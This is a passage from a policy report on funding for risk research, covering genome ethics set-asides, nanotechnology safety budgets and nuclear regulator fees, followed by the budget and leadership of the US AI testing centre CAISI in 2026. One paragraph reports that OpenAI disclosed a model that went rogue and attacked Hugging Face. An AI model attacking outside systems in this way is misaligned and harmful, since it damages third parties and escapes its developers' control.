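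Steady growth would have avoided part of the harm that followed the NIH doubling. At 5% a year, the imaginary agency's budget would have taken about 14 years to double. A freeze would then have reduced the number of new grants by about 16% in the first year, compared with 35% after the rapid rise. Universities would also have had time to adjust how many people they trained and hired. However, supporters of steady growth must win an increase every year, rather than for only a few years.

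A Senate bill would try to settle this in advance for farm research by giving USDA's research agencies 5% more in 2027 than in 2026, plus an adjustment for consumer prices, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prioritize funding for an expanded and sustained national investment*. The money would be mandatory, so it would not depend on annual appropriations. Research costs usually rise faster than consumer prices, but an extra 5% a year would more than cover the difference.

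## Research on the risks of a technology: genomics, nanotechnology and nuclear power

Farm and medical research can give people something they want, such as cheaper food or a cure. Research on the risks of a technology can only help prevent harm, and its findings may delay the technology. The United States has paid for such research in genomics, nanotechnology and nuclear power for decades, under very different rules. Congress reserves a fixed share of a larger budget for research on the ethics of genomics. It lets each agency decide how much to spend on nanotechnology safety research. It charges nuclear companies for most of the cost of regulating them, including the regulator's own research.

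### How the genome project came to study itself

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, was the first head of the Human Genome Project at NIH. *Self-Critical Federal Science* describes how he answered a reporter's question at a press conference in October 1988 by setting aside 3 to 5% of the project's budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). He made the decision on his own. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that two official planning studies had already raised the ethical issues. Forced sterilisation in the United States and the crimes of Nazi Germany had also shown how governments could misuse ideas about heredity.

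The Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, had made no such promise. At a hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that people would judge whether to take the department seriously by whether it set money aside. The department then committed 3% of its genome budget. NIH also began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. In 1993, Congress turned the NIH promise into law, requiring "not less than 5 percent".

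The programme received $1.57 million in 1990, $18.9 million in 2016 and about $23 million in 2021. From 2018 to 2021, its share of the genome institute's spending on outside research stayed between 5.1 and 5.4%, little more than the legal minimum. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly chaired the programme's working group in 1996, thought the division absurd and suggested "50:50" instead.

A percentage has an advantage over a fixed sum because supporters do not have to win an increase every year. When Congress doubled NIH's budget, ethics researchers could expect a share of the institute's growth without lobbying for it. The 1993 law probably mattered too. It covered only NIH. The Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million on its ELSI programme by the end of fiscal year 1999, compared with more than $58 million at NIH, and later closed the programme. This comparison suggests that the law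 helped but does not prove it, since the department's programme had a staff of one and human genetics was never the department's main business.

The set-aside was also cheap for the geneticists. Dolan and colleagues cite observers who called it an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson would pay to get on with the science. Over time, the programme created its own supporters by training people. In 2020 it spent about $4 million, 18% of its budget, on training. Other countries copied the idea. The Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics programme in 2001, and some Norwegian programmes allocate 2 to 5%.

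How well a percentage protects a budget depends on the total it is applied to. Dolan and colleagues describe the 1993 law as covering the budget of NIH's genome centre, but the institute that succeeded it now calculates the 5% from its grants to outside researchers. The rule also depends on there being a genome institute, which the administration's rejected plan to merge NIH's institutes could have put in doubt.

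### Papers and policy

In its early years, the programme awarded grants and also had a working group of outside experts, which ran task forces on insurance and privacy. The group's recommendations reached the White House. In 1996, Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned and accused his centre of interfering with the group's budget and positions. Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission and that its autonomy needed some limits.

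An outside review then recommended moving policy work to a committee that would advise the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and the groups that replaced them mostly advised on grants. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins wanted to get rid of a troublesome group or to move its work somewhere better suited to it. Either way, the programme lost much of its independence but kept its money, so the loss was not visible in its budget.

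Critics have complained ever since that the programme produces scholarship instead of policy. In Benowitz's *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, Stanford's Paul Billings says it fell short in creating a "regulatory arena". Andrews went further and claimed that Watson had wanted it to fail. By her account, he told a meeting, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." She had fallen out with the project by the time she published this, so her account is weak evidence of his intentions.

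The complaint that the programme changed nothing goes too far. Dolan and colleagues credit research of this kind with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics, a company that had patented human genes. They also list better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data among its results. However, Dolan and Cho work at a centre that the programme funds, and the programme's own contribution is hard to isolate because many other people campaigned for the same changes.

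A better criticism is that nobody had the job of turning the research into policy. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended a separate advisory commission, arguing that the grants were designed to support academic work. The programme's own advisers wrote in 2005 that a grants programme inside a federal agency could not properly present policy recommendations to Congress or the president. Dolan and colleagues suspected that research funded by the geneticists' own institute also avoids hard questions about genetics, but they had not reviewed the grants to find out.

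### Nanotechnology: safety research without a reserved share

Nanotechnology means making and using materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. Substances can behave differently at this scale, so a material that is harmless in bulk may react differently with lungs or rivers as tiny particles. The federal government has coordinated its nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2003 law assigned responsibilities for environmental, health and safety research. The law's authorisations expired after fiscal year 2008, and bills to renew them failed in three Congresses, but agencies kept funding the work.

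The initiative has no budget of its own. Its total is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology, so the safety figure depends on which projects officials label as safety research. Labelling is difficult because the same study can have several uses. For example, a study of how nanoparticles travel through the body could help a toxicologist or a company that wants to deliver a drug. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2008 that nearly a fifth of the projects reported as safety research for 2006 were not mainly about risk.

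The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were also critical. One of their committees concluded in 2008 that the government's plan for safety research lacked the essentials of a strategy. Another recommended in 2012 separating the officials in charge of safety research from those promoting the technology. The Academies' 2025 review of the initiative was about its laboratories, instruments and staff. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) lists the review's six main recommendations, none of which concerns safety.

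The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* put safety research at nearly $650 million from 2005 to 2012, or about $80 million a year. That is 3.6% of the almost $18 billion the whole initiative had received since 2001, though the true share for those years was somewhat higher because the larger total includes four earlier years. By 2024, the nearest equivalent was $53.9 million, or 2.4% of the initiative's budget. Safety research seems to have shrunk by about a third before adjusting for inflation, while the initiative grew from about $1.8 billion in 2013 to $2.2 billion.

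The comparison is rough because the category has changed. JD Supra's *NNI Publishes Supplement to President’s 2018 Budget Request* still calls it "Environment, Health, and Safety", but the government now uses "responsible development", which may cover different projects. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the National Science and Technology Council. NIOSH is the federal institute that studies dangers to workers.

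| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible development | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |
| – of which NIH | 19.1 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| – of which NSF | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| – of which NIOSH | 10.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Whole initiative | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 |
| Responsible development as a share | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The president's request for 2026 would have cut the initiative by 36% from its 2024 level and responsible development by 71%. Congress refused the deep cut to NIH, so the final figure for 2026 is probably higher. The request still shows what officials gave up first when they had to find savings. NIOSH would have ended its nanotechnology work, although factory workers are likely to breathe in more nanoparticles than anyone else.

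A smaller budget for safety research may be reasonable, since nanotechnology has not caused a well-known disaster and twenty years of research may have settled some of the most urgent questions. But the Food and Drug Administration's spending on nanotechnology has risen from just under $8 million a year to between $11 million and $12 million because companies are sending it more products to review, so more people are likely to come into contact with these materials. The budget figures don't show whether agencies cut safety research because they had learned enough or because nobody was asking for it.

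### Nuclear safety research before and after Three Mile Island

Nuclear safety research had much stronger institutional backing. In 1974, Congress gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office so that the agency would have an independent source of technical information. The law (*42 USC 5845*) established the office and its director but did not guarantee its level of funding.

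The commission's largest project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, a small reactor where engineers could test whether emergency cooling would work after a large pipe broke. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a minor fault and a stuck valve rather than a large broken pipe. According to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, the accident was the main reason research shifted towards more complicated accidents and what happens when a reactor core melts.

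The commission's research budget was $52 million in 1975, $209 million at its peak in 1981 and about $108 million in 1986. Consumer prices doubled between 1975 and 1986, so the 1986 budget was worth about as much as the 1975 budget. The table converts the budgets into 1986 prices and separates the contracts that went to the Idaho laboratory, most of which were connected with the test reactor.

| Millions of 1986 dollars | 1975 | 1981 | 1986 |
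|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho laboratory | 42 | 98 | 19 |
| All other research | 64 | 154 | 89 |
| Total | 106 | 252 | 108 |

A test reactor in Idaho accounts for more than half of the fall in research spending after 1981. An expensive test reactor should close when its experiments are done, so that cut may not have been a loss. But spending on the rest of the research also fell, by about 42%, while the number of working reactors was still rising. The commission stopped studying advanced reactors and did less research on radioactive waste and the health effects of radiation. It protected the subjects that the Three Mile Island accident had made urgent, and doubled its spending on risk assessment between 1981 and 1986.

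The accident therefore had a more lasting effect on what the commission studied than on how much it spent. It may have helped raise the budget to its 1981 peak, but much of that increase paid for a test reactor that the government had planned years earlier. Energy research funding peaked at a similar time, in 1980, and Reagan's administration also cut it.

The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) attributed the cuts in nuclear safety research to the federal deficit and to the administration's view that industry should do more. Its committee said that research without an obvious, immediate benefit is cut first when budgets shrink. It also blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's leaders for not defending the research and for managing it badly. *1987 NRC budget* reports that the commission's total budget fell by another $26 million the next year, to $405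 million, with most of the reduction in research contracts with the national laboratories.

Industry did not fill the gap. The utilities' joint research institute spent about $65 million on nuclear research in 1985, only about a third of it on safety, and its nuclear budget had been falling after inflation since the late 1970s. The Department of Energy spent more on nuclear power than the commission did, but mostly to develop new reactors. The accident led companies to pay for one large study of core melts, partly to deal with the commission jointly while it considered new rules. A regulator's research can therefore attract private money when it might lead to expensive rules.

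### Charging the industry

The National Research Council's committee wanted companies to pay for more of the safety research, since they benefited from it, and wanted the government to keep funding long-term and exploratory work. In 1990, Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover roughly its whole budget from fees on licence holders, and later lowered the proportion to 90%. The commission charged companies directly for reviewing their applications, but most of the money came from an annual fee on everyone with the same kind of licence, and this fee paid for research.

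Fees protect an agency from cuts meant to reduce the deficit. If Congress cuts $10 million from research that taxpayers fund, the deficit falls by $10 million. But if licence holders repay the agency's whole budget, the same cut also reduces its fee income by $10 million, so the deficit doesn't change.

Some federal figures are misleading because fees cover most of the commission's budget. The commission had $944 million to spend in 2025, less than a fifth below its 1987 budget of $405 million, which would be worth about $1.1 billion in 2025 prices. USAFacts reports that net federal spending on the commission fell from $1.51 billion in 1980 to $169 million in 2025, a drop of almost 90% after adjusting for inflation, but that measure leaves out the spending covered by fees.

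The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget still moved with the industry's prospects. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a policy group, says it rose by two-thirds in preparation for a revival of reactor building and then fell back. The commission's *Congressional Budget Justification* for 2021 reports that its budget had fallen by 17% since 2014 and its staff by 25%. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) puts the budget cut at more than 30% since the mid-2010s, possibly because it adjusted for inflation, and attributes the cut to plant closures and a shortage of applications.

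Research fared worse than the agency as a whole. In 2001 Richard Meserve, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told experts reviewing its research programme that the programme's funding had been falling for more than a decade, even before adjusting for inflation (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance*, 2001). Much of that decline came after the fee law, so fees had not protected the research. In 1997 the commission had tried to set a minimum by drawing up criteria for the "core research capabilities" it needed to keep. The experts thought the research budget was too small even for those.

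The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* summarises the views of a 17-member panel from industry, government, universities and campaign groups. Their general view was that funding was "at a dangerously low level". They put the shortfall at $4 million to $12 million a year, a small sum for an industry with about a hundred reactors. The panel did not try to reach a consensus, and the commission, which organised the review and published the summary, wanted a bigger research budget. But some members worked for the companies that paid the fees, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

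Many members thought that full cost recovery placed too heavy a burden on licence holders. Several objected in particular to charging companies for anticipatory research, which addresses problems the regulator may face in future. They accepted that this research was valuable but wanted taxpayers to fund it. A company has much less reason to pay for a study that may help a competitor, or lead to a rule that costs it money, than to pay for the review of its own reactor.

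In Wilson's terms, the fee shifted the cost of the research from taxpayers in general to a few dozen companies, while the benefits were still spread across the public. Taxpayers had hardly noticed what they were paying, but companies that receive an annual bill will notice, and they have lobbyists. The fee therefore made the research funding more reliable, but it also gave a better-organised group an interest in reducing that funding.

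The way the commission chose its research had a similar effect. Much of it began with a formal request from the staff who license and inspect reactors, so the results had users inside the agency, which the genome ethics programme lacked. But inspectors rarely ask about reactors that have not been built. The commission spent 10 to 20% of its research budget on emerging issues, which the panel thought too little.

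Later cuts fell on research that accidents had shown to be important. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the nuclear industry, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made several such cuts under a cost-cutting programme called Project Aim. The commission stopped developing ways to track radioactive material that reaches water after a severe accident, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. It also cut fire research to save $935,000, about a thousandth of its budget. In 2001, the commission's own advisers had singled out its plans for fire research as particularly good.

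### Parent programme, accidents or funding rule?

Research on a technology's risks does not always grow with the technology. Nanotechnology safety research did not keep up with the rest of the initiative, and nuclear safety research did not grow as more reactors opened. Genome ethics research kept pace with its parent programme only because the law tied them together. Without such a rule, officials seem to treat risk research as one of the easier things to cut.

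An accident may create a research programme or redirect it, but it apparently cannot sustain the funding, as Downs's account of public attention would predict. Three Mile Island had a large effect on the topics of nuclear research, but within seven years the budget had fallen back to its 1975 level in real terms. Fukushima did not prevent the cuts under Project Aim. The genome programme's budget grew for three decades without any accident.

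The funding rules best explain how safety and ethics research fared in the three fields. Genome ethics had a steady budget because the law reserved a share for it. Nanotechnology safety had no such share, so its funding was left to the agencies' discretion. Fees sustained the nuclear regulator but did not protect its research. These are only three cases, though, and they differ in other ways. The genome share was small enough for geneticists to tolerate, and a 5% share of a much larger programme might have met more resistance. Each rule also protected less than its supporters wanted. The genome ethics programme kept its budget but lost the working group that had let it contribute to policy.

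### Where AI differs

The genome project was a public programme, so Congress could reserve part of its budget for research on its risks. Companies pay for most AI development, so 5% of public AI research funding would be tiny compared with total spending on AI. To match the genome project's share, a government would have to collect money from developers, which would make the arrangement more like the nuclear fee.

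A nuclear fee works because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. Most AI developers need no comparable licence, so a government would first have to decide whom to charge. Research on ageing pipes also stays useful for the decades a reactor runs, whereas an AI company may replace its main model within months. If a safety research programme waits for regulators to request a study, as the nuclear one often did, it could finish after the model has been replaced.

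Genome ethics research was also cheap, because its main cost was the time of lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, who did not need their own sequencing laboratories. Much AI safety research requires expensive computing and access to models that companies have not released, so a share of funding that would pay for enough scholars may be too small for the experiments.

Safety research could be even harder to count in AI than in nanotechnology. Reliability research also helps companies sell their models, so an agency that had to spend a fixed share on safety could meet the target by relabelling commercial work. The nanotechnology figures were open to similar relabelling even though no agency had a quota to fill.

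## The United States: CAISI and the National Science Foundation

Congress funds CAISI, the government's main body for testing AI models, through one sentence in a statement that accompanies the yearly spending law for its parent agency, NIST. University researchers compete for grants from NSF, which has no permanent budget line for AI safety research. Congress reserves a share of the genome institute's budget for ethics research and makes nuclear companies pay for their regulator, but it has made neither arrangement for AI safety research.

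### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it, though no law required them to. The administration asked Congress for about $50 million for the institute for fiscal year 2025. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the institute received $10 million that year, the same as in fiscal years 2024 and 2026. If its costs rose by 3% a year, the 2026 funding bought what $9.4 million would have bought in 2024, or $8.3 million if they rose by 10% a year.

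In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. New recruits are the easiest federal staff to dismiss, and the AI Safety Institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old. NIST eventually let far fewer people go, but the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left.

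The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and the department presented the new centre as industry's main contact in government. The name changed again in the autumn of 2026. According to the tabloid site RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and a White House spokesperson said the name should reflect the technology's full promise. By the end of September, NIST had changed the title of its general AI page to *Super intelligence*. By November, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

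CAISI's work seems to have changed less than its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with CAISI who said it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had under Biden. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research.) CAISI's stated purpose has shifted, however. NIST now justifies the center's budget by the need for American dominance in AI, and lists studying Chinese models among the center's main tasks.

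### A floor for AI and a ceiling for CAISI

Federal Budget IQ quotes the instructions that Congress attached to the 2026 spending law. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million and still followed the instructions. CAISI's $10 million is part of the $55 million, which is itself part of NIST's $843.9 million laboratory budget, so adding these figures together would count the same money more than once.

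Published figures for CAISI's 2026 budget range from $10 million to $15 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives it $11 million. Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to update their computer systems. NIST's $11 million is about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute.

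A loan is a poor substitute for annual funding. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that since May 2025 the Technology Modernization Fund has prioritized projects that will repay it in full, though it may still accept partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity work. If CAISI had to repay the whole $10 million loan over five years from an unchanged annual budget of $10 million, it would have $8 million a year left, and the loan would have moved spending forward without adding to it.

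NIST has also been slow to spend the AI money it already had. For 2025 it had $51 million for AI and committed only $38.2 million, about three-quarters. It had 81 AI posts but only enough staff to fill 67 full-time. NIST can carry unspent research money forward, and it planned to commit $70 million to AI in 2026, well above that year's new funding. The spending was therefore delayed rather than permanently lost, but a year's delay is long when AI developers replace their models within months.

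The number of posts in NIST's research account as a whole fell from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, but many of the posts were already empty. The account paid for 2,218 full-time staff in 2025, and NIST expected that number to rise slightly to 2,281.

### How NIST's total rose while its laboratories lost money

Nearly all of the rise in NIST's 2026 budget came from earmarks, while funding for its laboratories fell. NIST also received an extra $40.2 million to maintain its own buildings. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from a June 2026 update by Gates and Szakal.

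| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The loss is hard to see because Congress put $405.3 million of the earmarks into Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the account that also funds the laboratories. That account grew by 46%. Federal Budget IQ correctly reported the growth as an increase of $392 million over the 2025 level, but that figure doesn't reflect what NIST's scientists received. The Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee described the whole $1.85 billion as money to maintain American leadership in fields such as quantum science and AI, although more than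 a third of it was earmarks.

People who wanted more money for the laboratories used the same total. In April 2026, Carnegie Mellon University, a software industry association and 24 other organisations wrote to the House's chief appropriators to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited the $1.85 billion and urged Congress to maintain and then increase "these funding levels". Congress could have kept to that total by adding earmarks for local projects, without giving the laboratories any more money. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, avoids this problem by leaving earmarks out of its charts unless otherwise noted.

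### A rise for CAISI and a cut for its neighbours

For 2027, the administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. Gates and Szakal give the new total as $28 million, and NIST's budget submission gives $27 million. The difference comes from an inflation adjustment. The submission raises the existing AI budget by $0.9 million to cover higher costs and counts only the $16.1 million on top of that as new, while the June update counts the full $17 million.

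The same request would cut the laboratories' total budget by $114.7 million, or 14%. Excluding AI, their budget would fall by about a sixth. The biggest cut in dollars is to basic research on measurement, which would lose $52.9 million, a fifth of its budget. The administration gave much the same reason for cutting quantum science as for cutting biotechnology. It wanted agencies to meet their legal duties as cheaply as possible and to concentrate on work that fitted its priorities.

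Gates and Szakal list quantum science and biotechnology among the areas that NIST would "protect", but the submission would cut them by 32% and 35% after inflation. This is partly because both had just received large increases, and quantum science would return to its 2025 level of $62 million. NIST would keep all 130 of its quantum posts but cut spending on contracts, equipment and grants, including grants to some universities.

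The House bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president requested. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee put the cut at $119 million from the 2026 level. The bill would also restore the manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to end, and add $274.6 million of earmarks. Congress spared NIH and NSF from deep cuts in 2026, but NIST's laboratories have fewer obvious defenders. A manufacturer that gets advice from a federal programme, or a town that gets a new building, can see where the help came from, while the gain from a better measurement method is spread thinly across thousands of firms.

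The increase for CAISI would pay mostly for testing. NIST planned to spend $11 million of it on rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million on research and on publishing evaluations. Only about $0.8 million would go to grants. One would expect this split when ministers and companies are waiting for results, but testing also needs better methods. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White*, 2026) that there is still no standard way to test how safely an AI agent acts, even when it only books a flight. Earlier tests checked whether the agent had booked the right flight, and missed serious mistakes along the way.

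The request includes 34 new posts, mostly for scientists and engineers at salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. NIST assumed hiring would take time and budgeted for the equivalent of 25 people in the first year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that such experts can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". That could work for testing but suits long-term research less well, because the people who know why a method failed may leave before anyone tries again.

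### Directors, reports and the White House

CAISI's difficulties in 2026 came mainly from changes in its leadership and had little to do with its appropriation. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

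In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. In the budget request it sent to Congress that spring, NIST had proposed to judge the new spending by the number of evaluation reports CAISI published. It promised eight in 2027 if Congress approved the increase and four if Congress refused, with the numbers rising to 12 and five by 2031. If the ban continues, CAISI could score zero on this measure however much testing it does.

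Even if the budget grows, a ban on publication means that a test has almost no benefit beyond the fixes the developer makes. There are good reasons to withhold some findings, because a detailed account of how a model helps an attacker would also help attackers. But those reasons do not require withholding every report. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

CAISI also had little influence on the main decisions about models that year. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after a struggle among presidential advisers. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before the block, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. In the documents they published about their newest models, Anthropic and OpenAI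 credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. The companies choose what to include, so CAISI may have found problems that went unreported. Transformer also notes that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the centre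 more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. It pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy, and to a report on risks he had commissioned from outside advisers.

Publication stopped about five months before this report appeared, so the new arrangement probably didn't cause the halt, but it may make the halt harder to reverse. A centre with no permanent director has nobody well placed to insist on publishing, and informal instructions leave few records for Congress to examine. Supporters of the arrangement do have a point about influence. CAISI was formally independent of the White House in the spring, and few people there seem to have listened to it.

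CAISI's role is also unclear if companies hire their own evaluators. In September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the use of independent testing firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role that leaves for government tests. They could still be useful because a company can limit a hired evaluator's access or end the contract. But CAISI relies on voluntary access too, so it has a stronger position only while companies think it unwise to refuse the government.

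### H.R. 9363 and the Hugging Face attack

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation does not provide money, so Congress could pass the bill and keep appropriating $10 million. The authorised sum is also below the $27 million or $28 million that the administration requested for 2027. It would not rise with inflation, so if prices rose by 3% a year, the $20 million for 2032 would buy what $17.3 million buys in 2027.

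Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Transformer's sources instead attributed the lower figure to House rules, which stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. They said the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Brian Babin, the chairman of the House Science Committee, said he supported a higher sum but wanted to avoid anything that might delay the bill.

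The money had supporters in both parties. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. By August, OpenAI had also asked for more funding for CAISI. AI companies have little to lose by supporting CAISI. Its findings could lead to regulation, but it can't restrict anything itself, and its tests place little burden on developers and may reassure customers. Companies might be less supportive of a centre with the power to delay a product.

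In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and tools. At a House hearing the next day, Obernolte told Kratsios that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was, and said the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources but did not name a sum.

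Obernolte had asked for $100 million a month before the attack, and the administration had requested its increase in the spring. The attack strengthened the case for both requests, but neither Obernolte nor the administration asked for more afterward. The first funding decision after the attack was a stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September. It kept agencies at existing levels, so CAISI got nothing extra. The alarm could still affect funding, because Congress had not yet finished its first full budget since the attack, and energy research budgets went on rising for six years after the 1973 oil embargo.

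| Annual sum for CAISI | Source of the figure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | The stopgap continues this level |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation, approved in committee |
| $27–28 million | President's request for 2027 | Awaiting a decision by Congress |
| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn in June |

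Some members of Congress want to change CAISI's place in government as well as its budget. H.R. 9363 would order a study of moving it out of NIST. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would keep it in the Commerce Department but have it license private auditors of AI models. Others have discussed moving it to the departments of energy, defence or state, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to publicise dangers in a leading American product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with secret work, but it also has many larger programmes, so a small centre could be as easy to overlook there as at NIST.

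### After the December deadline

The stopgap runs out on 11 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still* reports that by 30 November none of the 12 spending bills for 2027 had become law, and that the House had passed three and the Senate none. The disputes holding them up are about the war in Iran and total defence spending, not AI.

Most people in Congress expected another stopgap. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes Senator Mike Rounds as having heard only of one lasting "until sometime in February or March". The White House suggested 31 March. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted to extend all funding into early 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026). Her party takes control of both chambers on 3 January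 and would then have more say over the final budgets. Her Republican counterpart in the House, Tom Cole, still hoped to pass as many full-year bills as possible. The odds of a shutdown on one prediction market were 17.5% on 3 December, according to the Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

When a programme can't wait for a full budget, an administration can ask Congress for an exception to a stopgap, known as an anomaly. The White House sent Congress a list of these requests in November. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions missile defence, the moon programme and the rules on hemp products. Press reports on the list don't mention CAISI. Without an exception, CAISI's funding increase has to wait for a full budget.

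If the next stopgap lasts until 31 March and Congress then gives CAISI the full $28 million, the centre would have spent about $5 million in the first half of the fiscal year and have $23 million left for the second. To use it all, the centre would have to spend more than four times as fast, and it could not hire 34 specialists that quickly. NIST could carry some of the money into 2028, but a later Congress might see the unspent balance and conclude that CAISI had asked for too much.

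The Senate committee released its own draft in November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no sum for CAISI. NIST's 2026 budget without earmarks was $1.18 billion, so the Senate's rounded figure probably means a modest cut to the rest of the agency, or a larger one if that figure includes earmarks. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST. As in 2026, the sum for CAISI will depend on the final detailed instructions that both chambers agree on.

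H.R. 9363 has a firmer deadline, because bills expire when a Congress ends. If both chambers don't pass it before 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Its support from both parties should make that easier, and a new bill would give the sponsors a chance to increase the $20 million.

### The National Science Foundation

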